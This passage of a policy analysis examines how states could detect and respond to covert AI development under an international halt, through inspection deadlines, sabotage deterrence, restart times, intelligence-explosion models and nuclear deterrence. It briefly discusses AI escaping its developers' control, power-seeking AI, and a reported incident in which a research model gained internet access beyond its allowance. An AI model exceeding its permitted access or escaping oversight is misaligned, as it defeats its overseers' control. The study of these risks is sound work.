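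Chip denial works slowly against a hidden project because the project would not have bought chips openly anyway. After exposure, it would limit the cheater's expansion only to the extent that the cheater's own factories could not replace the denied chips.

Inspections and attacks can both fail because models are easy to copy. If the cheater has moved its best model elsewhere, inspectors may find only the chips, and an attack will destroy only those. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after the cheater has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitors to check training as it happens, and both sides to agree beforehand on graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of market access.

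Planning the response in advance would save time. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments list the most likely violations and decide how they would respond to each before signing an agreement. They recognise that a government may not want to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat, but think that such preparation would help deter cheating. The United States did some of this kind of preparation in December 2017, when it began research on its own medium-range missile without breaking the INF Treaty and promised to stop if Russia returned to compliance. An honest state could keep a tested plan for restarting AI development.

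### The ladder in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days because they fear that AI could advance faster than diplomats work. A state that suspects another of cheating first sends it a notice. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The comparable deadline in the Chemical Weapons Convention is ten days, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

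If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the agreement's Executive Council for an inspection. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the cheater to surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

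All this could happen in little more than a week, much less than the 29 days that 100,000 H100s would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But the council begins with two members, the United States and China, and it can order an inspection or find a violation only if both agree. The deadlines therefore work well against a third country, but if either member suspects the other, the accused can block the inspection. Refusing would look suspicious, though a government might also refuse because the site holds military secrets.

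Protective Actions avoid this veto. They include hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Any party may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, which covers most unauthorised work. It should use them only as a last resort and, unless time is short, first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

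Under the draft, an American president could lawfully bomb a Chinese data centre without China's consent but would need that consent to inspect it. Negotiators could fix this by letting either member order an inspection of the other, perhaps a few times a year. The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to keep. Scher and colleagues include it partly to make clear beforehand which attacks the parties would accept, but a government that had secretly broken the main terms of an agreement would be unlikely to feel bound by this promise.

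### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power will let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states will therefore disable the project before it succeeds, and since every government can foresee this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

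Their ladder of responses starts with spying on the developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might blame bad luck. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres. The top step is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

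They think a developer would struggle to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to tell each other what would trigger an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

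The threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could help to enforce an agreement, although they dismiss a voluntary halt as ineffective because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A state that had fallen behind could make the threat without first rebuilding its own AI programme. Threats against targets other than the hidden chips might work even if nobody knew where those chips were.

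The main objection is that governments cannot easily tell how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that watching chips and data centres can miss improvements in methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model, R1, that had cost much less than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying is also dangerous, because a rival cannot tell whether a spy came to check on its work or to steal it. A government might fail to notice a real threat, or attack a company that was only expanding its cloud service.

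False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year, and analysts raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if it is cheating and 10 percent of the time if it is not. Only about 30 percent of alarms would then be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that complied with the agreement.

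Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and reply that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of depending on spies. Eventually, AI systems might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival is building a forbidden model. AI Frontiers answers that these systems do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

Under a restraint agreement, a government only has to establish that its rival is doing forbidden training or hiding chips, which is easier than judging how close the rival is to superintelligence. Small sites are still hard to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence supports this only for undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts.

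Both sides could also use sabotage. An honest state that resumes AI development will do so in large, well-known data centres, while the cheater's may still be hidden. The cheater would therefore have easier targets if it attacked to protect its lead.

### Getting a halted programme running again

Restarting AI development means giving up at least part of what the agreement was for. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government could restart just long enough to catch up and then offer to stop again, but the cheater would have to agree.

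A quick restart requires chips, staff and the models that were in development before the halt. The chips would probably still exist, because the MIRI draft lets people keep using today's AI, but they might not be ready for training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables to prevent it. They could also restrict how chips calculate, or install switches to turn the chips off remotely. All these measures delay an honest restart as much as they delay an open breakout. Refitting a large site might take weeks or months. If each of the two governments held a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips, a cheater could use its switch the day it was exposed.

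Staff are harder to keep than chips. Most researchers would probably return after a year if their government asked them to, but after ten years many would have retired or lost touch with the work. The MIRI draft would let them work on AI for medicine and other specific uses, which would keep some of their skills current. It also cites the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A similar programme could also keep AI researchers together in case their country needed them again.

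A halt should do little damage to unfinished models, because developers save copies during training and can continue from the latest one. Even a government that had destroyed its best models could train replacements fairly quickly if it still had the data and the methods. A million H100s would repeat a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days, though engineers would need longer to prepare the run.

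OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended the pause on 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause shows that a large developer can stop its most advanced work for eleven days and start again. It is weak evidence about a halt that lasts years, because OpenAI kept its staff, chips and unfinished models, and no foreign inspectors had altered its equipment. The end date also does not show when the work was back at full speed.

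These considerations suggest that a state that has kept its equipment and teams ready could restart in a few weeks, while one that has not would need several months or more. The restart time counts as part of the response delay because the covert project keeps advancing in the meantime.

### How long it takes to draw level

Suppose both states start level, the cheater works at a fraction c of full speed, and the honest state restarts at full speed after t months. By the same reasoning as in the first example, the recovery time is

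R = c × t / (1 − c).

The honest state recovers faster if it adds chips during the halt. The table assumes a detection lag of two years and a response delay of three months. In the last column, the honest state's compute doubles every six months during the halt, as in Gan's model, and research speed follows the same square-root rule. By the restart, the honest state has about 23 times its original compute and does research nearly five times as fast, while the cheater has only the chips it hid at the start.

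| Cheater's speed | Lead at the restart | Recovery with the old chips | Recovery with the new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixtieth | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 days |
| One-tenth | 2.7 months | 3 months | 2.5 weeks |
| One-half | 13.5 months | 27 months | 3 months |

The last column is optimistic because some steps, such as finding out why a run failed or testing a model for dangerous behaviour, take just as long however many chips there are. If a fifth of the work were like this, recovery from the half-speed project would take about six months instead of three. An agreement that froze the number of chips would leave the honest state with the slower recovery times in the third column.

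All the results in the table also depend on the cheater staying small. If it responded to exposure by moving to its country's declared data centres, where chips had also been accumulating, it could match the honest state's pace and keep its lead.

### Evidence from the American lead over China

China's position in 2026 shows how closely a country with fewer chips can follow the leader. China has only about one in eighteen of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's data, yet the AI Futures Project estimates that it is four to eight months behind the United States. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, estimates that the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, are six to eight months behind the frontier.

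Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that leads in AI do not last. But a lead of several months has survived into late 2026, so a follower can come close without overtaking. We also can't convert a difference in test scores directly into months of work.

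If the United States were the honest side, its lead of four to eight months would give it some protection. A hidden Chinese project that copied nothing and worked at a tenth of full speed would need 40 to 80 months to catch up. If China were the honest side, it would start behind, and any American cheating would widen the gap.

The comparison is less encouraging about whether an honest state could catch up. Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models and methods. An honest state that had fallen behind a covert project could copy neither, because the project would have no customers and would publish nothing. The state would have to get the cheater's methods from a spy, a defector or an inspection.

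Even an inspection might not help the honest state catch up, because under the MIRI draft, inspectors must protect a site's sensitive information and report only what bears on the agreement. Negotiators could instead require a proven cheater to hand over its methods and models. This would shorten the recovery considerably, perhaps to the time needed to load the cheater's model onto the honest state's chips. But it would also give a second government the technology that the agreement was supposed to prevent, so anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI would oppose it.

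### When more chips stop being enough

After a restart, an honest state has the advantage of using its chips openly. If it has k times as many chips as the cheater, its research is √k times as fast under the square-root rule. With 10 million chips against 100,000 hidden ones, k is 100, so the honest state's research is ten times as fast under that rule and 36 times as fast under the AI Futures Project's sixfold rule.

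This assumes that both sides have equally good AI to help with the research. If the cheater has better AI, it gets more research out of each chip. Once its models make research √k times as productive as the honest state's models do, they offset the honest state's advantage in chips. The honest state then stops catching up, and it falls further behind if the cheater's models keep improving faster.

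In Gan's model, research productivity rises tenfold between the Automated Coder milestone and the end of development. To cancel the honest state's advantage, a cheater with a hundredth of the chips would therefore need to nearly finish development while the honest state was still at that milestone. A small hidden project would take many years to do that. If the sixfold rule is right, a tenfold gain in productivity would not be enough.

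The required gain is much smaller if the cheater gets more chips. Suppose an exposed Chinese project took over all of China's 1.1 million chips while American developers used 10 million. The American advantage in research speed would drop from ten times to three, so Chinese models that made research three times as productive would cancel it. Exposing a hidden project could therefore make it more dangerous, if the cheater already had better models and lacked only the chips to use them. The honest state would then have to copy those models or stop the cheater from using the additional chips, because restarting alone would not be enough.

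## Whether a hidden lead could become decisive

Given enough time, a cheated state can usually regain what it has lost. Some strategists expect that it would not get the time. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call their view the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain so much power that it can disarm its rivals cheaply and stay on top for good. For a covert project, the argument needs five premises:

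1. The project builds AI that can do AI research without people.
2. Progress then accelerates so much that a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.
3. The cheater turns that gap into military or political power before its rivals respond.
4. The power is great enough to overcome nuclear retaliation.
5. The cheater stays in control of the AI it has built.

The argument fails if any of its five claims is false. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 3 percent.

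### Automating AI research in secret

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents, which write and run code autonomously, perform on its research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

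Completing nearly half the tasks is far from doing the whole job. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row and nobody stepped in, it would succeed about 0.04 percent of the time. Any work that people still have to do also limits how fast the whole can go. If a quarter of the research needed people working at their old pace, the whole could go at most four times faster. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so some of these hold-ups remain.

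How much a covert project still had to automate would depend on when the agreement began. The project would also need chips to run its agents. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at the prices customers pay. If use kept doubling every month, it would grow 64-fold in six months. A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips could not keep up with that growth, and every chip it used to run agents would be one fewer for experiments.

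Outsiders might not notice when a project passed the point of full automation, especially if the project were secret. The LessWrong post *Research acceleration: the view inside OpenAI* quotes a member of the team behind the report warning that, by default, only a few frontier laboratories will see recursive self-improvement happen.

### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Once AI does all the research, a feedback loop begins in which AI improves its own software and the improved AI does more research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this loop with a fixed number of chips. They start from AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

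In their model, leaving out some constants, the level of software S improves at the speed

dS/dt = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β).

L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and C is the computing power for experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. β slows progress as the easy improvements run out. Because AI now does the thinking, L grows in proportion to S. With C fixed, the outcome depends on the ratio

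r = λα / β.

The loop accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of S then takes less time than the last, and it fades if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates, at least at first. They expect automation to initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They assume software has a limit between six and sixteen factors of ten above the starting level, and that r falls to zero as AI approaches it.

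From these ranges they estimate a 60 percent chance that the loop fits at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it fits ten years into one. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers. They report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less, doubting that such a loop would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in software.

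The estimates assume that the project has all the chips of a leading company. A hidden project would have far fewer, and both its AI researchers and their experiments need chips. For example, 100,000 H100s would be roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's stock. With a twentieth of the chips, the research input falls by a factor of 20 and the speed by a factor of 20^λ, which is about six if λ is 0.6. The number of chips does not appear in r, however, so a shortage slows the loop but does not change whether it accelerates.

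The table shows how long ten doublings would take from the median starting speed. Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, or about three years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both chips and software. The figures use λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5 for illustration and ignore the limit on software.

| r | Each doubling takes | All the chips of a leading company | A twentieth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
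| 0.6 | 15 percent longer than the last | 18 months | 9 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 9 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3 percent less | 8 months | 4 years |
| 2.0 | 10 percent less | 6 months | 3 years |

At r = 1.2, a cheater using a twentieth of the chips for six months would gain about four months' worth of progress. If the honest state then automated its own research on twenty times as many chips as the cheater, it would catch up in about five weeks.

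Even this may overstate what the hidden project could achieve. The formula assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, at a diminishing rate, and Davidson and Houlden say this assumption matters a great deal. If some questions can only be settled by experiment, a project with few chips gets stuck sooner. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson discuss the same bottleneck, along with the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. In a summary of the paper, they reply that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so each could keep getting faster. Better algorithms could help a secret project in the same way, but the project would start with slower training runs and fewer experiments.

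### From months to a gap that matters

A time lead is worth more when progress is fast. If AI advances at four times the recent pace, a six-month lead equals two years of progress at the recent pace. When the pace returns to normal, a six-month lead equals only six months of such progress. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the gap to keep growing once research is automated, but it can grow only while the leader is still accelerating.

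Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and see no reason why a state at any given level should dominate a rival one level below. A state at level 30 might well dominate a rival at level 15 but be unable to do much to one at level 29. They also doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate, because others can steal its models. AI companies generally reach only the second or third level on a common five-level security scale, and keeping out the best-equipped states would require the fifth.

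The argument about theft is weaker for a project that the honest state has not found. But a project small enough to hide also moves slowly, so its lead may be too small for the honest state to need to steal its work.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap. If the gains were gradual, other states would start their own projects and keep up, or would see the danger early and interfere. A secret project would avoid both reactions, but Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size probably could not stay secret.

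### Turning capability into power

Before a government can threaten other states with better AI, it has to turn that AI into something that changes what they can do. The possible ways of doing this differ greatly in how much construction they need. The times below are rough judgements.

| Route | What it needs besides AI | Time to matter | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A way into the target's systems | Days to months | Often nothing until the damage appears |
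| Influence campaigns | Accounts and an audience | Months to years | The messages, if not their source |
| Drone swarms | Factories, materials and trained units | Years | Supply chains and exercises |
| Missile defence | Sensors, interceptors and tests | Years | Radar sites and test launches |
| Industrial growth | Mines, power stations and robots | Years | Almost all of it |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essays for an American victory in the AI race. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he predicts superhuman hacking, billions of drones and an "industrial explosion". He thinks militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. Even if he is right about the speed, a cheater would need years to build such a lead, and most of what it built would be visible to satellites.

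The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even the speed would be so great. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, somebody would still have to set up the factories and fit the new weapon into an army, which takes thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. More intelligence would not remove those conflicts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that supports a similar conclusion: military strength depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

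Two other contributors to the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors might therefore see a new robot factory without knowing its purpose, but the honest state would at least have something to ask about.

Hacking avoids all of this, so a cheater that wants to stay hidden would naturally choose it. Fearon accepts that a state whose AI could find every flaw in its own systems and disable an enemy's command networks would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. He does not know whether that is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's systems, he expects war to become slightly less likely, since no general could be sure that a complicated attack would work.

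Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that before advanced AI, very few cyberattacks did severe, targeted damage, even in wars that involved leading cyber powers. They also expect a well-funded AI project to use its own AI to fix flaws. But a halted state would be doing that with older models, and it might not know that the cheater had better ones. The cheater would also not need to defeat the halted state's army if it could disable the well-known data centres where that state would restart its AI development.

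### Nuclear weapons as a limit

Aschenbrenner's most ambitious claim, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, is that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the threat to nuclear deterrence seriously for other reasons. AI might locate an opponent's submarines, missiles and warheads, and fast autonomous weapons might destroy the opponent's command posts before anyone could order retaliation.

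Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a leakproof defence is likely. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the target has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. The target can lower the attacker's odds further by using decoys, or by choosing its launchers' locations by coin toss, which no AI can predict. An attacker who hacked the command system would still have to destroy the weapons before the target repaired the system.

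Missile defence also cannot stop bombs that do not arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American defences. States could also smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities in advance. If sensors could find submarines throughout the oceans, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal.

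A nuclear state can therefore survive next to a much stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

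His argument is weaker when the lead is secret. Many of his countermeasures are steps a worried state would take, and a state that doesn't know it has fallen behind may not be worried. This matters less than it might, because governments designed their submarine and missile forces to survive a surprise attack by an opponent whose methods they could not foresee.

The other weakness in Fearon's argument is that it depends on what people can imagine. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and argues that policy cannot be planned around unlimited powers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They write that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas pondering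 how humans could defeat them. Fearon is more convincing about AI a few years ahead of today's, and Rendall and colleagues are more convincing about AI far beyond that, which a small hidden project would need many years to reach.

A cheater could still do the honest state serious harm without challenging its nuclear deterrent, because nuclear weapons deter invasion much better than they deter spying, sabotage or an attack on an ally that has none of its own. Fearon thinks, for example, that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan.

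A lead could also cause a war without being decisive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, true or not. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty as the main danger and thinks a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow one. By her reasoning, a hidden project is close to the worst case because it prolongs the period in which neither side knows how advanced the other's AI is.

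Rendall and colleagues consider preventive war somewhat unlikely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over a data centre that looks harmless. But the researchers add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Discovering a covert project could therefore be the most dangerous moment for the honest state, even if the cheater's lead was small.

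### If the cheater loses control

A state gains nothing by building the most powerful AI in the world if the AI does not obey it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger is greatest when the advantage would be decisive, because superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely fast, and fast improvement leaves the least time to find out whether a system is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability.

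The developers share some of this concern. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki set out the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

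A secret project would probably be worse than most at keeping control of its AI. It would have a small staff, could not ask outside experts to check its work, and would be in a hurry because inspectors might find it. But a slow project has longer to study each model, and a government that feared its own AI could stop developing it.

The honest state can take little comfort from any of this. Let c be the chance that the cheater keeps control of a dominant AI, D the honest state's loss if the cheater then dominates it, and X its loss if the AI escapes everybody's control. The expected loss is

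c × D + (1 − c) × X.

If D is 60 and X is 100 on some common scale, the expected loss is 64 when c is 90 percent and 80 when c is 50 percent. The less likely the cheater is to control its AI, the more the honest state can expect to lose, unless uncontrolled AI would be less harmful than foreign rule. A lower c also means that more of the loss comes from X, which the honest state could not reduce by catching up.

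The danger may still protect the honest state by making cheating unattractive. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result with a table of payoffs. They start from the values they attribute to supporters of a race: 3 to each side if both hold back, 2 to each if both race, and 4 to a state that races alone while its rival gets 0. Their arguments about risk reduce the payoff when both race to 1, and their doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3. A state then gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back.

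The paper leaves the rival's payoff at 0 throughout, which is odd because if the winner is less likely to achieve dominance, the loser should be less likely to suffer it. According to the paper, only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order could change too. If being left behind were worth more than 1, a state that discovered cheating would do better to stay halted than to join the race. Whether it is worth that much depends on the same five premises.

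It is also unclear who "the cheater" would be. Katzke and Futerman expect that whoever controls superintelligence would gain unprecedented power at home as well as abroad. A covert project necessarily answers to few people, and its managers might no longer need the leaders who ordered it. Those leaders' promises to other governments would then mean very little.

### Two six-month leads

Suppose the honest state exposes a covert project, and the cheater moves it into declared data centres and automates AI research there. The honest state has as many chips as the cheater and, if nothing stops it, automates its own research six months later. Both feedback loops begin at the median speed, with r at 1.2 and the same exponents as before.

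The table gives the cheater's lead in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden's range for the limit on software runs from six to sixteen factors of ten above the starting point. "Near" refers to the low end of that range and "distant" to the high end.

| Months after the cheater automates research | Rival running, near limit | Rival running, distant limit | Rival stopped, near limit | Rival stopped, distant limit |
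|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 7.8 |

In the first case, the cheater uses its lead to design weapons. By month 6 its AI is more than two years ahead of its rival's, and it has designs for superb drones and interceptors. It has built hardly any of them, because the factories are still under construction. The honest state watches the construction, moves its submarines and gets its own research loop running. As the cheater's software approaches its limit, each improvement takes longer, and the honest state gains on it. After two years the lead is equivalent to between five and sixteen months of ordinary progress. The honest state may have lost secrets, influence and perhaps an ally, but it is still independent and is catching up.

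In the second case, the cheater uses the same lead to attack its rival's data centres from month 5. Training runs fail for no obvious reason, cooling systems break down, and the honest state never automates its research. The lead now grows with every month that the attacks succeed. The honest state could threaten nuclear retaliation, but it would first have to be sure who was responsible. Mueller warns that this problem makes covert attacks hard to deter by threatening punishment. After a few years of attacks, the cheater has had time to build the factories as well.

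The two cases differ in the third premise, that the cheater can turn capability into power before the rival responds. The chips, the software and the six-month gap between the two sides are the same in both cases, and the cheater keeps control of its AI in both. Even in the second case, nuclear weapons might leave the honest state in a position like North Korea's, safe from invasion but unable to get its way in most disputes. The cheater's attacks would also have to keep succeeding. If one of the honest state's well-isolated data centres escaped them and ran long enough to automate research, that state would be back in the race, further behind than before but gaining again once the cheater's progress slowed.

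## What cheating is expected to cost, and how to reduce it

A covert project does most of its harm if it overtakes the honest state before anyone can respond. Three quantities determine how likely that is: the chance h that the other side obtains convincing evidence in any given month, the overtaking time T, and the response delay d. The honest state has to find the project within its first T − d months. The chance that it fails is

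P = (1 − h)^(T − d).

This example uses a response delay of three months and the two detection rates suggested earlier, 10 percent a month for a large project and 2 percent for a small one. If overtaking takes twelve months, P is 39 percent for the large project and 83 percent for the small one. If it takes ten years, P is close to zero for the large project and 9 percent for the small one.

These four cases are not equally plausible. A project that could overtake within a year would probably be large, so the 10 percent rate suits it better, and one that needed ten years would probably be small. The worrying exception is a small project that keeps copying the leader's methods. With a fiftieth of the follower's chips, it would overtake in 25 months by the earlier estimate. At 2 percent a month, it has a 64 percent chance of doing so before a response takes effect.

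### From chances to losses

Violations that the honest state answers in time still cost it something. Suppose it starts six months ahead and the project wears that lead down steadily, by 6/T months every month. If being overtaken is only a setback, the honest state can still respond afterwards. The average detection lag is 1/h, so its average loss, in months of lead, is

(6 / T) × (1/h + d).

If being overtaken is decisive, those cases have to be counted separately from the ones in which cheating is caught in time. Suppose a month of lost lead counts as 1 and a decisive defeat as 500, a number chosen only for illustration. The average loss is then 500P + (1 − P)A, where P is the probability of being overtaken and A is the average number of months of lead lost when cheating is caught in time.

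| Overtaking time, monthly detection | Chance of being overtaken (P) | Lead lost if caught in time (A) | Average loss if overtaking is a setback | Average loss if it is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, 10% | 39% | 3.7 | 6.5 | 196 |
| 12 months, 2% | 83% | 3.9 | 26.5 | 418 |
| 120 months, 10% | Near zero | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 120 months, 2% | 9% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 49 |

When overtaking is decisive, violations caught in time add little to the total, about 2 of the 196 in the top row. The total then depends almost entirely on P and on how bad a defeat would be, which people disagree about most. When overtaking is only a setback, the honest state loses less than three months of lead to a ten-year project, even at the lower detection rate.

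A cheater would probably have to pull ahead, not just draw level, to gain a decisive lead. If it needed to be six months ahead and kept up the same pace, the twelve-month project would take 24 months. Its chance of success would fall from 39 to 11 percent at the higher detection rate and from 83 to 65 percent at the lower. All these losses are conditional on the other side cheating. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected loss is a fifth as large.

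### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows h, the monthly chance of detection, and using a single average for it makes long projects look less likely to succeed than they are. If h is equally likely to be 10 percent or 2 percent, a ten-year project's chance of success is the average of its chances at those two rates, 4.7 percent. Putting the average rate of 6 percent into the formula gives 0.07 percent.

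The cheater can also choose the size of its project and change it over time. It might spend three years improving its methods with very few chips, at a 2 percent monthly risk of detection, and then gather a large cluster for the last six months, at a 10 percent monthly risk. It would have a 26 percent chance of staying hidden throughout. A project that was large from the beginning would have about a 1 percent chance of staying hidden for as long.

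Leaders may also be unconvinced by the evidence. If they act on only half of what their inspectors find, a 10 percent detection rate is effectively 5 percent, and the chance of being overtaken within a year rises from 39 to 63 percent.

Governments could accept weaker evidence, but they would then accuse more innocent states. The United States, relying on weak evidence, wrongly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six American agencies split three to three that year on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. President Reagan sided with the three that thought it had. Those agencies had estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic signals without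 allowing enough for the difference in geology between the American and Soviet test sites. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 showed the mistake, and the first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

A false charge about test sizes did little damage, but a false charge under an AI halt could restart the race. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent each month, the chance of at least one in ten years is 70 percent. If a false alarm ends the agreement, both sides lose the full benefit of keeping it instead of racing. A government that is too quick to conclude that the other side is cheating can therefore lose as much as one that is too slow.

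### When cheating pays

The same chances determine whether the project is worth starting for the cheater. As in Iklé's case, deterring it requires that the chance of being caught in time, multiplied by the penalty, exceed the chance of success multiplied by the gain. For the twelve-month project, the penalty has to be about two-thirds of the gain at the higher detection rate and five times the gain at the lower one. For the ten-year project at the lower rate, a penalty of a tenth of the gain is just about enough.

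China would get the benefit of a slower America just by signing the agreement, so losing that benefit is part of the penalty for being caught cheating. This answers part of an objection from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, that the slowdown would make signing and cheating worthwhile for China even if its hidden project failed. Suppose the whole slowdown is worth 10 to China and exposure would forfeit half of it. The penalty is then 5 without any further punishment. By the same condition, that would deter a twelve-month project if success were worth less than about 8 at the higher detection rate, or less than 1 at the lower rate.

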